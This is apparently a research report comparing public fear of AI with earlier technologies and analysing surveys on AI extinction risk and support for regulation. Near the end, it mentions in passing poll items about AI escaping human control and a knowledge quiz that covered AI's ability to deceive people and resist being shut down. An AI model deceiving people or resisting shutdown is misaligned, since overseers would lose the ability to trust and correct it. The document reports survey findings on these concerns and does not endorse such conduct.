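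Interviewers asked about an organism that would greatly increase farm production but might wipe out some local plants or fish. If the chance of that was 1 in 1,000, 55 percent would approve its use, but only 46 percent would if the risk was "unknown, but very remote". Having a number seems to have reassured people, even though 1 in 1,000 is not especially small.

### Genetically modified food

Americans largely continued to tolerate genetic engineering after genetically engineered food reached shops. The historian Daniel Kevles told the trade publication BioWorld that sales of the Flavr Savr, a gene-altered tomato, would be a more significant test of public opinion than any poll. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the tomato in 1994. People bought it, and its maker withdrew it a few years later mainly because it cost too much to grow and ship.

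European opinion of genetically modified food changed abruptly in the late 1990s. A clearly labelled purée made from modified tomatoes sold well in British supermarkets from 1996. Late that year, modified soya arrived from America mixed with ordinary beans, so shoppers could no longer tell what they were eating. Only months earlier, the British government had admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. The European Union's Eurobarometer surveys recorded falling support for modified food in most member states between 1996 and 1999, and by 2010 opponents outnumbered supporters by about three to one. Supermarkets removed modified ingredients, and governments blocked new approvals from 1999 to 2004.

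Europeans hadn't turned against gene technology as a whole. *Public Attitudes About Specific S&T-Related Issues*, a review of polls from the 2000s, found them about as favourable to biotechnology as Americans and Canadians. The timing also makes it hard to blame the technology alone. The mixed shipments took away people's choice, which tends to increase dread, and the beef scandal had just given them a reason to distrust officials' reassurances.

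Most scientists did not share the public's doubts about genetically modified food. In 2014 surveys by the Pew Research Center, 88 percent of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science said it was safe to eat, compared with 37 percent of American adults, the widest gap on any issue in the study. A shopper who gets no cheaper or better food from a modified crop has little reason to accept even a small risk, although many scientists attribute such gaps to ignorance.

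The European Community adopted binding rules on releasing modified organisms in 1990, several years before the purée went on sale in Britain. The United States relied mainly on existing food, pesticide and plant laws, and Congress did not pass a national labelling requirement until 2016. Europe therefore had earlier and stricter rules, but also more fear. Some people may have taken the strict rules as a sign that there was something to worry about, although the food scandals are a more likely cause of the fear.

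Monsanto, which came to dominate the field, had asked for regulation before it had a modified crop to sell. The New York Times reported in 2001 that four of its executives visited Vice President George Bush in late 1986 to ask for federal rules, while the administration was cutting regulation elsewhere. They hoped government oversight would give consumers confidence. Unlike Berg or Altman, they weren't telling the public that their product might cause a catastrophe.

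### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnologists make materials and devices with features roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a metre across. Many people in the field feared that nanotechnology would become "the next GM food". Campaigners demanded a moratorium in the early 2000s, and Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* depicted a swarm of nanoparticles that kills people. But when Hart Research polled American adults in 2008, about half had heard nothing at all about nanotechnology.

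Nanotechnology researchers worried more than the public about some of the technology's risks, a partial reversal of the usual gap between experts and the public. In *Scientists Worry About Some Risks More Than the Public* (2007), Scheufele, Corley and colleagues compared a survey of these researchers with a telephone survey of American adults. About 30 percent of the researchers and about 20 percent of the public were concerned about new health problems, while 20 percent of the researchers and 15 percent of the public were concerned about new pollution. Researchers who handled the particles presumably knew that nobody had properly tested whether they were toxic. The public worried more about lost jobs and privacy.

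Low fear of a new technology, such as this calm about nanotechnology, may just mean that nobody has yet given people a reason to take sides. In a 2009 experiment by Kahan and colleagues, cultural values made little difference to the views of Americans who read no description of nanotechnology, but divided those who read a short, balanced description of its risks and benefits.

Governments regulated nanotechnology slowly and piecemeal. In 2006, the city council of Berkeley, California, required companies to disclose their work with nanomaterials. The European Union passed a rule on labelling nanomaterials in cosmetics in 2009. The US Environmental Protection Agency did not require manufacturers to report on nanoscale chemicals until 2017, about 16 years after the federal nanotechnology research programme began.

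Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea of nanotechnology, warned in 1986 that self-copying machines might consume the living world, a scenario known as "grey goo". In 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, urged researchers to give up some work on nanotechnology, genetics and robotics because of the danger of extinction. Neither man ran a nanotechnology company, and Drexler later played down grey goo as a realistic risk. DuPont, which made nanomaterials, worked with an environmental group on a voluntary safety framework. The public feared nanotechnology less than these warnings would lead one to expect, which suggests that technologists' talk of extinction is not enough to frighten people.

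### Computers, the internet and social media

People worried about computers in the 1960s, mostly about their effect on jobs and privacy. The German state of Hesse passed the first data protection law in 1970, and in 1974 the US Congress limited what federal agencies could do with personal records. Most people liked the internet when it reached their homes. In 2014 Pew found that 90 percent of American internet users thought it had been good for them personally, and 76 percent thought it had been good for society, a share that was still 70 percent in 2018.

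People's views of the companies worsened faster. Pew found that the share of Americans who thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country fell from 71 percent in 2015 to 50 percent in 2019. In 2020, when Facebook was 16 years old, 64 percent said social media had a mostly negative effect on the country. Most of the people who complained also used social media, which makes their concern different from the fear of a nearby nuclear reactor.

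In 1996 Congress protected websites from most liability for what their users posted, and over the next two decades it added little regulation apart from privacy rules for young children. The European Union's general privacy regulation took effect in 2018. In 2022, eighteen years after Facebook launched, the EU adopted the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create.

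Facebook began prominently asking for regulation in March 2019, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an article in the Washington Post. He asked governments to set rules on harmful content, election advertising, privacy and moving data between services. He repeated the request in 2020, and the company later ran advertisements calling for new internet laws.

These requests came while federal regulators were investigating Facebook, a year after news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of its users. Critics suspected regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve itself, because Facebook could afford compliance costs that would seriously harm a smaller rival. Zuckerberg may also have been sincere. Five years later, Congress had not passed a general privacy law.

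### The five cases beside AI

| Technology | When opinion turned | First binding rules | What developers said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Majority against a local plant by 1978, about 20 years after the first commercial plants | 1954 law, before commercial plants | Physicists warned about weapons; companies wanted public insurance |
| Recombinant DNA | Alarm from 1975; by 1986 most people wanted research to continue | Conditions on federal grants in 1976; city ordinance in 1977; no act of Congress | Scientists paused their own work and asked for guidelines, then opposed legislation |
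| Genetically modified food | 1996 to 1999 in Europe; no comparable turn in the US | 1990 in Europe, before products were on sale | Monsanto asked for rules but vouched for safety |
| Nanotechnology | No clear turn | Local rule in 2006; European cosmetics rule in 2009 | A few technologists warned of catastrophe; DuPont backed voluntary standards |
| Computers, internet, social media | About 2015 to 2020 for social media companies | Privacy laws from 1970; European platform law in 2022 | Facebook asked for rules from 2019, after a scandal |
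| AI | More people concerned than excited by 2023 | European AI Act, in force from 2024 | Heads of leading companies warned of extinction and asked for rules |

The claim that AI is unusual combines claims about how much people fear it, how quickly they came to fear it, and who warned them about it.

The histories give no reason to rank AI as the most feared technology. An article published by the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, called nuclear energy the most extreme case of public fear out of proportion to experience. It cited surveys in which Americans and Japanese dreaded reactor accidents as much as nuclear war and more than any other modern risk. More recently, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre in their area, including 48 percent who strongly oppose it, whereas 34 percent strongly oppose a nuclear plant. But people can object to a data centre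 because of noise, water use or electricity bills without fearing AI.

Public concern about AI does seem to have grown quickly. In a separate Pew series, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release. Nuclear power and social media took more than a decade to lose majority goodwill. However, genetically modified food lost European support within about three years of reaching the shops, and gene splicing went from a specialist technique to the subject of a packed city hearing in the same time. The comparison also depends on the starting date. If it starts in the 1950s, when researchers began working on AI, the public seems very slow to worry.

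The warnings from AI company heads are the best evidence for treating AI as a special case. Scientists had warned about their own inventions before, including physicists in 1945 and biologists in 1974, but few of them were selling anything. Monsanto and Facebook, which were selling products, asked for rules without suggesting that those products could end in disaster. In 2023, the heads of several competing companies said that the technology they were developing and selling might contribute to human extinction, a warning with no equivalent in the five earlier cases. The biologists went further in one respect by stopping the experiments that worried them.

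Some scholars see this as a familiar pattern. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben compared worries about social media with those about radio in the 1940s, when one study classed more than half of the children it covered as severely addicted to crime dramas and films. In Orben's account, a new technology spreads, adults become alarmed, and politicians turn to scientists for answers. The scientists start from scratch each time, and before they finish, people are worrying about a newer technology. If most such alarms fade, the one about AI probably will too.

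The pattern fits social media well and gene splicing fairly well, but it does not explain why nuclear power was popular for twenty years before opinion turned, or why nanotechnology caused so little alarm. The fact that past alarms faded also does not show that they were mistaken. People stopped worrying about gene splicing after hundreds of studies found no harm, and containment rules may have prevented some accidents. Each hazard has to be judged on its own evidence. A good record so far is especially weak reassurance about extinction, because if one had happened, nobody would be alive to observe it.

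These five cases also cannot settle what makes a technology frightening. All are well known, four of them partly because people fought over them. A list that included lasers, microwave ovens and contact lenses would make public fear look much rarer. Earlier cases also influenced later ones. Before Asilomar, Berg studied Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, and nanotechnology's promoters studied what had gone wrong with genetically modified food. If Altman and Amodei learned from Asilomar or from Facebook, AI's history is partly a response to the earlier ones, and comparing them cannot show what would have happened if AI companies had said nothing.

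## Surveys that ask about AI and other dangers side by side

Old polls about nuclear power and recent polls about AI are hard to compare. A survey that asks the same people about several dangers at once avoids most of this problem, and is the only direct measure of how much people fear AI compared with other dangers. The results still depend on which dangers the researchers list and how they let people answer. In April 2023, two American surveys that made different choices measured worry about AI ending humanity at 46 percent and 4 percent.

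### A minor risk in 2018

In 2018, four years before ChatGPT, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed American adults for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group then based at Oxford. They took 15 global risks from a World Economic Forum report, simplified the descriptions and asked each respondent about five of them. *General attitudes toward AI*, part of their 2019 GovAI report, defines a global risk as one that could significantly harm at least 10 percent of the world's population. Respondents estimated the chance that each risk would happen within 10 years and rated the damage it would do, on a scale where 2 meant moderate and 3 meant severe.

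Respondents rated weapons of mass destruction the most damaging, at 3.0 on average, and put the chance of their use at 49 percent. They considered natural disasters, cyber attacks and extreme weather both likely and damaging. AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of living things) ranked near the bottom for both likelihood and damage. Respondents expected AI to do about as much damage as a failure to address climate change, but thought the damage from AI was less likely.

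The percentages are hard to believe, because taken literally they mean that Americans expected about eight of the 15 disasters within a decade. Zhang and Dafoe suspected that many people had tended to pick the middle answer, 40 to 60 percent. That would affect every risk on the list, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages. The public's low rating of AI also matched expert opinion at the time. In the Forum's survey, nearly 1,000 experts rated harm from new technologies, a category that combined AI with synthetic biology and geo-engineering, as less likely and less damaging than other risks.

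The ten-year limit may have hidden some fear. Later in the same survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked about machines that could outdo the typical person at almost all economically useful work. Twelve percent of respondents expected the result to be "extremely bad, possibly human extinction", and another 21 percent expected it to be bad on balance. Yet the median respondent saw a 54 percent chance of such machines within ten years. Zhang and Dafoe suggested that people might expect the machines soon and the harm later. Many respondents may also never have connected the two questions, since they had probably thought little about either. Although respondents ranked AI low among risks, 82 percent agreed that AI, robots or both need careful management.

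### Why AI scored both 46 percent and 4 percent

YouGov surveyed 1,000 American citizens from 7 to 11 April 2023, about two weeks after the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause. It asked how likely each of nine possible causes was to end the human race and, unless people thought it impossible, how concerned they were about it. Forty-six percent were very or somewhat concerned about AI, which ranked fifth behind nuclear weapons and world war (66 percent each), a pandemic (53 percent) and climate change (52 percent). AI ranked seventh on likelihood, with 44 percent calling it at least somewhat likely to end humanity, compared with 70 percent for nuclear weapons.

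In the same month, the think tank Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) estimated that 42 percent of the public would choose nuclear war. Climate change came second, an asteroid third, a pandemic fourth with 8 percent, and AI last of the five named causes with 4 percent.

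Both results can be right. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 40 percent chance that nuclear war will wipe out humanity some day and a 30 percent chance that AI will. If a pollster asks her about each separately, she may well call both "somewhat likely". If she can choose only one, she picks nuclear war, and the results don't record her worry about AI. If everyone answered as she does, 100 percent of people would call AI a somewhat likely cause in the first survey, and nobody would choose it in the second.

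Separate ratings also let people worry about several dangers at once. YouGov's nine concern figures add up to 418 percent, so the average respondent was at least somewhat concerned about four of the nine ways humanity might end. A quarter were concerned about an alien invasion. Yet when YouGov first asked about the end of the human race in general, only 43 percent were concerned, fewer than the 66 percent who were then concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it. These answers are logically inconsistent, and naming a cause seems to make the danger more vivid. The 46 percent figure for AI therefore probably includes a good deal of worry that the question produced, while the 4 percent figure leaves out everyone who considers AI a serious danger but not the most likely one.

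In August 2025, 1,128 American citizens surveyed for YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) saw a list of 11 possible causes of extinction and could choose up to three. Of these respondents, 55 percent chose nuclear war, 34 percent climate change, 26 percent a pandemic, 22 percent an asteroid and 16 percent "robots / artificial intelligence".

In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name the things most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years. The survey gave them three blank spaces instead of a list, because a list reminds people of dangers they might not have thought of. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked its work. Climate change came first at 58 percent, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42 percent, pandemics at 37 percent, and asteroids and other cosmic events at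 25 percent. Nine percent named AI, about the same as the 10 percent who named natural disasters such as storms and earthquakes.

Rethink Priorities compared these figures with a 2023 YouGov poll in which Britons picked up to three causes from a list. In that poll, 17 percent picked AI and 38 percent picked climate change. Nearly everyone in the Rethink Priorities study filled in all three spaces, whereas YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two causes each, so most causes should have scored higher in the newer study. Climate change did, but AI scored about half as much. (Nuclear weapons also scored lower, partly because many people simply wrote "war". War and weapons of mass destruction together reached 75 percent.)

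Rethink Priorities offers two possible reasons for AI's drop. AI may have low salience as an extinction risk, so that people find it plausible when they see it on a list but don't think of it themselves. Or people may think of it but worry that it would look silly to write down, in which case the open question underestimates how many have it in mind.

| How people answered | Survey | AI | Nuclear war or weapons |
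|---|---|---|---|
| Rated their concern about each cause | YouGov, US, April 2023 | 46% | 66% |
| Picked up to three from a list | YouGov, US, August 2025 | 16% | 55% |
| Named three without a list | Rethink Priorities, Britain, summer 2024 | 9% | 42% |
| Chose one from a list | Elsey and Moss, US, April 2023 | 4% | 42% |

AI's score falls much faster than that of nuclear weapons as the format gets stricter. The surveys also differ in date and country, so the table is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that many people worry about AI as one danger among several, but few consider it the main one.

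Elsey and Moss also asked how much people worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives, and 72% worried only a little or not at all. Rethink Priorities (2023) acknowledged that it had no comparable figure for other issues, and people might give much the same answer about nuclear war.

### AI beside other technologies in Europe

Surveys that list possible causes of extinction compare AI with wars and asteroids, but seldom with other technologies. The best recent comparison with other technologies is Eurobarometer's *European citizens' knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology* (2025), a survey of 34,207 people in the European Union and eight other countries in September and October 2024. Interviewers asked whether each of nine areas of technology would have "a positive, a negative or no effect on our way of life" over the next 20 years.

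In the EU, 55 percent of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect, the lowest share for any technology in the survey. Nuclear energy was next at 56 percent, followed by space exploration at 65 percent, biotechnology and genetic engineering at 67 percent, brain and cognitive enhancement at 73 percent, and nanotechnology at 76 percent. Vaccines, information technology and renewable energy all scored higher than these. The share for information technology, which includes the internet, was 24 points higher than the share for AI.

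Three years earlier, in 2021, 61 percent of EU citizens had expected a positive effect from AI and 46 percent had expected one from nuclear energy. By 2024, AI had lost six points and nuclear energy had gained ten. According to Eurobarometer, such changes should be read with caution because the pandemic forced interviewers in some countries to work online in 2021. But the change of method could explain this result only if it helped one technology and hurt the other. Europe's energy crisis after Russia invaded Ukraine probably explains much of nuclear energy's gain, which was the larger change. AI's decline also mattered, because AI would still have been ahead if it had kept its 61 percent.

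Whether people view AI or nuclear energy more favourably also depends heavily on the country. In France, 66 percent expected nuclear energy to have a positive effect, compared with 44 percent for AI. In Austria, 67 percent expected nuclear energy to have a negative effect, while 45 percent expected AI to have a positive one. Danes were almost equally favourable to both.

The survey shows that Europeans have lower hopes for AI than for most new technologies, although more than half still expect it to do good. Low hopes don't necessarily mean fear, since people could also answer that a technology would have no effect. Romania was the only EU country where more people expected AI to have a negative effect (48 percent) than a positive one (40 percent). The figure for genetic engineering covers medicine as well as food, and modified food alone would probably have scored lower.

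### AI among everyday fears in America

Chapman University in California surveys people every year about their fear of AI and many other dangers, from sharks to war. According to Popular Science's *What Americans fear most in 2025* (2025), 1,015 adults answered questions about more than 60 fears that year. Chapman ranks the fears by the share of people who say they are "afraid" or "very afraid".

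Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 11 High to Low* (2025) ranks "Artificial Intelligence (AI) Replacing People in the Workforce" 17th, at 49.2 percent. The item was not on the 2024 list. Corrupt government officials came first at 69.1 percent, and a loved one becoming seriously ill came second at 58.9 percent. North Korea using nuclear weapons was just ahead of AI at 49.8 percent. AI's exact rank means little, because nine other fears were within five points above it.

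Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 10 (2024) and Wave 11 (2025)* (2025) records that fear of being unemployed rose from 30.1 to 44.6 percent in one year. AI may have caused some of that rise, but existing worries about work may also have made people more likely to say they were afraid of machines taking their jobs.

The next survey, conducted in spring 2026, ranked AI much higher. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported that AI "harming the political process" came third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and AI "hurting the economy" came seventh, just after a general financial collapse. Fears about AI had never reached the top ten before. Tangermann's *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI Than a Loved One Getting Cancer* (2026) noted that fear of AI had overtaken fear of a loved one becoming seriously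 ill or dying.

That headline overstates the change. The 2025 survey had one question about AI and the 2026 survey had at least five, which gave AI more chances to reach the top ten. Fear of AI replacing people at work, the only AI item on both lists, fell from 17th to the low twenties. This drop doesn't mean people had become less afraid of it, because three of the new AI fears ranked above it, which alone would have moved it down to 20th.

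The wording probably affects the answers too. Corrupt officials have topped the list of fears for more than a decade, so a person who fears AI "harming the political process" may mainly be afraid for the political process. Likewise, a person who fears AI harming the economy may mainly be afraid for the economy. Still, a large share of respondents did not dismiss the idea that AI would do much harm to either.

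Chapman's respondents who used AI a lot worried about it less, possibly because familiarity reassures people or because enthusiasts use AI more. YouGov found the reverse in April 2023, when 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. The two surveys asked about different harms, and the people who use AI have changed. In early 2023, users were disproportionately young, and young people were also more worried about extinction in general.

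### Whether AI has overtaken other fears

The clearest evidence that fear of AI has grown comes from Britain, where YouGov has asked the same question about extinction for years. According to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial intelligence…* (2023), 5 percent of Britons picked AI as one of the most likely causes in 2016. Rethink Priorities cites a figure of 17 percent for 2023, more than three times as high.

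A danger's rank also depends on what else is in the news. In January 2022, 43 percent of Britons picked nuclear war, one point more than climate change. After Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, YouGov found that 61 percent picked it, while every other cause stayed about the same. A new pandemic could likewise lower AI's rank without making anyone less afraid of AI.

Small changes in rank can also be due to chance. Six weeks after the August 2025 poll, YouGov asked another 1,101 Americans about the same list for *The Rapture* (2025). AI fell from 16 to 12 percent and from fifth place to seventh, below a religious apocalypse and below earthquakes and volcanoes. Four points is close to the largest drop that chance would usually produce between two polls of that size. The later poll also asked about God, the Bible and the end of the world before the list, which may have made people think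 of other dangers.

In both polls, AI remained far behind nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic. Elsey and Moss's finding that few Americans see AI as the leading threat to human survival therefore still held in late 2025, though their figure of 4 percent may be out of date.

Concern has risen since then, at least among American liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 percent of them were concerned about this in 2026, up from 42 percent in 2023. Among conservatives the share barely moved, from 45 to 44 percent. Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. But these questions cover only AI, so they cannot show whether concern about AI has grown relative to concern about nuclear war.

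The question format affects which side of politics looks more afraid. When YouGov let respondents pick only three causes in August 2025, 18 percent of Republicans and 12 percent of Democrats picked AI. But 56 percent of Democrats picked climate change, compared with 12 percent of Republicans, so Republicans had more choices left for other dangers. The 2026 question had no such limit, and liberals were clearly the more concerned group.

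Voters who think AI could destroy humanity rarely treat it as a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered American voters taken between 29 May and 3 June. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. Twenty-five percent of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue, so only about 2 percent thought it likely and also named AI. Most of the voters who named AI must have had other reasons, such as jobs or data centres.

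Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 finding that Americans see AI as a minor danger is out of date. Americans now rank AI's effects on politics and the economy alongside war and financial collapse. Europeans expect no more good from AI than from nuclear energy. Fear of AI has clearly grown, but when people have to choose what is most likely to end humanity, most still pick something other than AI.

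## What people fear from AI and which rules they want

People who tell pollsters they worry about AI may be thinking of their jobs, their electricity bills or human extinction. Different rules would address each worry, and the statement that lab leaders signed in 2023 covers only extinction. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 show which worries are common but can't rank them exactly.

### Jobs, misuse and loss of control

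Job losses are among the most widely expected harms. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79 percent of Americans said AI would reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years. People worry less about their own jobs. In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), 57 percent of the British public expected widespread unemployment, but only 38 percent of workers worried that AI would replace them.

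The same gap appears for harm in general. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. They found that 48.6 percent thought AI would be highly risky for society, but only 24.1 percent thought so for themselves. So at least half of those who saw a high risk to society had in mind a harm that would probably not affect them. That could be other people's unemployment or a disaster after their lifetime, but not extinction in the next few years.

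People tend to believe gloomy predictions about jobs. In the British survey, 56 percent agreed with Dario Amodei's 2025 prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Only 25 percent agreed with the World Economic Forum that AI would create twice as many jobs as it displaced by 2030. People who already expected mass unemployment would have agreed with Amodei, so this doesn't show that he persuaded anyone.

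In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 57 percent of Americans surveyed expected AI to help medical research. Far fewer expected it to have a positive effect on the economy (19 percent), mental health (17 percent) or household utility costs (14 percent).

Worry about misuse and loss of control is harder to measure because many people have never thought about advanced AI. The polling firm Bryson Gillette therefore described it to respondents before asking about its risks in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults published by the Future of Life Institute. Sixty-four percent said the risk of AI pursuing its goals in harmful ways was a good reason not to develop AI that matches human experts. Sixty-three percent said the same of a massive concentration of wealth and power, 61 percent of mass unemployment,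 and 61 percent of military surveillance and automated weapons. For AI far beyond human ability, 66 percent said losing control of it was a good reason not to develop it, and 66 percent said the same of possible extinction.

These figures are too close together to show which risk people fear most. Respondents judged each risk separately and could agree with all of them, as in YouGov's 2023 survey of ways humanity might end. They agreed with the benefits just as readily, and 83 percent called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI.

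Some people probably find misuse easier to imagine than loss of control because they believe AI only follows instructions, so any danger must come from the people giving them. Eom and colleagues found that 41.5 percent at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems, which produce text or images, "can only do what humans tell them to do", while a third disagreed.

Parents may worry more about AI harming their children than about it harming themselves. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey that asked American adults how far they agreed with four statements about harm from AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. Agreement was highest for harm to future generations (5.07), lower for harm to the respondent personally (4.39), and lowest for human extinction (3.86). However, "future generations" is only a rough stand-in for today's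 children. In Britain, only 20 percent of those surveyed thought the education system was preparing young people well for a world shaped by AI.

### What people mention without a prompt

In June 2026, 52 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center (2026) that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and 9 percent said it made them more excited than concerned. The next month, Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults to name the most important problem facing the country, without offering a list. Less than half a percent gave an answer that Gallup classed as "advancement of computers/technology", even though people could name more than one problem. Poor government came first at 28 percent, followed by immigration at 12 percent.

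Some people who mentioned unemployment may have been thinking of AI, but only 1 percent mentioned unemployment. The question also understates worry about AI because it asks about problems facing the country "today", and people expect much of AI's harm later. Someone can also be sincerely worried about AI and rank it tenth among the country's problems. Still, a politician who looked only at the Pew figure would badly overestimate how much voters think about AI.

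### Rules, even at the cost of speed

Most people say they want rules for AI, even if the rules slow its progress. In a 2025 Gallup survey, reported by Vigers and Lall in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development. Nine percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. In the King's College London survey, 66 percent of the British public wanted close regulation of AI companies, even if it slowed innovation.

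The Gallup question is easy to agree with. It refers to "maintaining" rules without naming any, and it combines safety with data security. Someone who only wants to keep their medical records private would give the same answer as someone who fears extinction. Most respondents (79 percent) also said it was important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59 percent must have wanted both the rules and the lead.

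Americans were less sure who should write the rules. Vigers and Lall found that 54 percent wanted the government to write them and 53 percent wanted companies to agree on a shared set, with some people choosing both. Only 16 percent would let each company write its own. Americans were clearer about testing, with 72 percent wanting independent experts to check AI systems before release.

People have little faith in businesses to behave well without supervision. In 2026, 27 percent told Gallup that they trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. The question covered any business that uses AI, so it doesn't measure trust in OpenAI or Anthropic.

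Many people who are optimistic about AI still want more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65 percent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Among the small group who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive, 43 percent agreed.

For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 and asked them to choose between pairs of specific policies for the most advanced AI. The institute calls its research independent, but it campaigns for AI regulation.

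| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

The wording probably increased some of these majorities. The option for mandatory standards offered protection against bioweapons and AI escaping human control, while the option for no regulation made users solely responsible for illegal activity. Few people will choose an option that seems to permit bioweapons. The choice between required and voluntary review is a fairer test, because both options include a review.

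The institute also asked people whether they agreed with individual statements. Eighty-six percent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 84 percent agreed that the risk of losing control is serious and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, and the statement about Congress combines two claims.

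Across eight questions about federal oversight, support ranged from 59 to 78 percent, so a majority favored it under each wording. Gallup and the Annenberg Public Policy Center also found large majorities for rules. Support for a ban on more powerful AI depended much more on the alternative offered. Voters chose a ban over no regulation by 63 percent, but only 21 percent chose it over mandatory standards, so reporting that most voters want a ban would be accurate but misleading.

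### Trust and support for restrictions

Bullock and colleagues examined how support for restricting AI relates to trust in governments, AI companies and the technology itself. They surveyed 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023, around the time three lab leaders signed the extinction statement. The survey measured support for slowing AI development and for banning some kinds of AI, such as AI smarter than humans.

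The researchers used regression to estimate how support differed between people who differed on one trait but were alike on the others in the model. They reported the results in standard deviations, which measure how far answers typically lie from the average. Support for a slowdown was 0.23 standard deviations higher for each additional standard deviation of trust in government, or about a third of a point on the seven-point scale. It was 0.27 lower for each additional standard deviation of trust in AI companies and 0.37 lower for trust in AI. Results for bans pointed the same way, although the link with trust in companies was weaker.

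The result for government holds only when comparing people with similar trust in companies and AI. People who trust government usually trust companies too, and without adjusting for trust in companies and AI, trust in government had almost no relationship with support for restrictions. Two of the three questions in the measure also asked whether governments had the power to regulate AI, which is not quite the same as trust. When the researchers used only the question about trusting governments, the link with support for a slowdown fell from 0.23 to 0.09.

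These findings do not show that raising trust in government would make people want stricter rules. People who already want restrictions may persuade themselves that government can enforce them, or a general belief in public action could lead people both to trust government and to want stricter rules. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test causes with these data.

When they added perceived risk to the model, it became the strongest predictor, and the model explained 46 percent of the variation, up from 20 to 28 percent. Trust in companies then no longer predicted views on bans. This may be because trusting the companies mainly makes AI seem safer. But some of the link between perceived risk and support for bans is almost automatic, since a person who expects AI to cause extinction will usually want to ban AI smarter than humans.

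### Who worries, and whether using AI reassures people

Women are consistently more worried than men. The AI Policy Institute found that 65 percent of women were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 47 percent of men. In Britain, 18 percent of women and 30 percent of men thought AI was positive for humanity.

The two parties differ less on AI than on most American issues. Eom and colleagues found almost no difference in how risky Democrats and Republicans thought AI was for society. But 77 percent of Democrats told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 53 percent of Republicans. Some Republicans may have heard that question as a criticism of President Trump. Among people with jobs, 50 percent of Democrats worried about losing work to AI, compared with 32 percent of Republicans.

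Surveys differ on whether older or younger people worry more about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 73 percent of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 41 percent of those under 35. Eom and colleagues found the reverse: 57.4 percent of people aged 18 to 25 saw a high risk to society, compared with 44.1 percent of those 65 and over. Young people in the institute's poll were also more excited about AI, which could hide their worry when a question asks which feeling is stronger. But Gallup also asked people to weigh harm against good, and 47 percent of adults under 30 said AI does more harm, compared with 39 percent of all adults. The institute polled only likely voters, which may explain part of the difference.

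Americans' opinion of AI has worsened as the technology has spread, which suggests that familiarity has not lowered fear. By early 2026, Americans were using chatbots more than ever (Pew Research Center, 2026), and the share telling Gallup that they knew at least a fair amount about AI was also rising.

Comparisons between AI users and other people are more mixed. Vigers and Lall found that 46 percent of AI users trusted it at least somewhat to make fair decisions, compared with 31 percent of all adults, but this may be because people who distrust AI avoid using it. British university students, who use AI much more than workers do, were more likely than the general public to call it positive for humanity (43 to 24 percent). They were also more likely to expect it to destroy jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest (34 to 22 percent).

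Knowing more about AI doesn't seem to reassure people either. Bryson Gillette quizzed people on what AI can already do. Of the high scorers, 79 percent considered possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of the low scorers. The quiz covered AI's ability to deceive people and to resist being shut down, so a high score partly meant a person had already heard alarming things. People who merely described themselves as experts were relatively open to unrestricted development.

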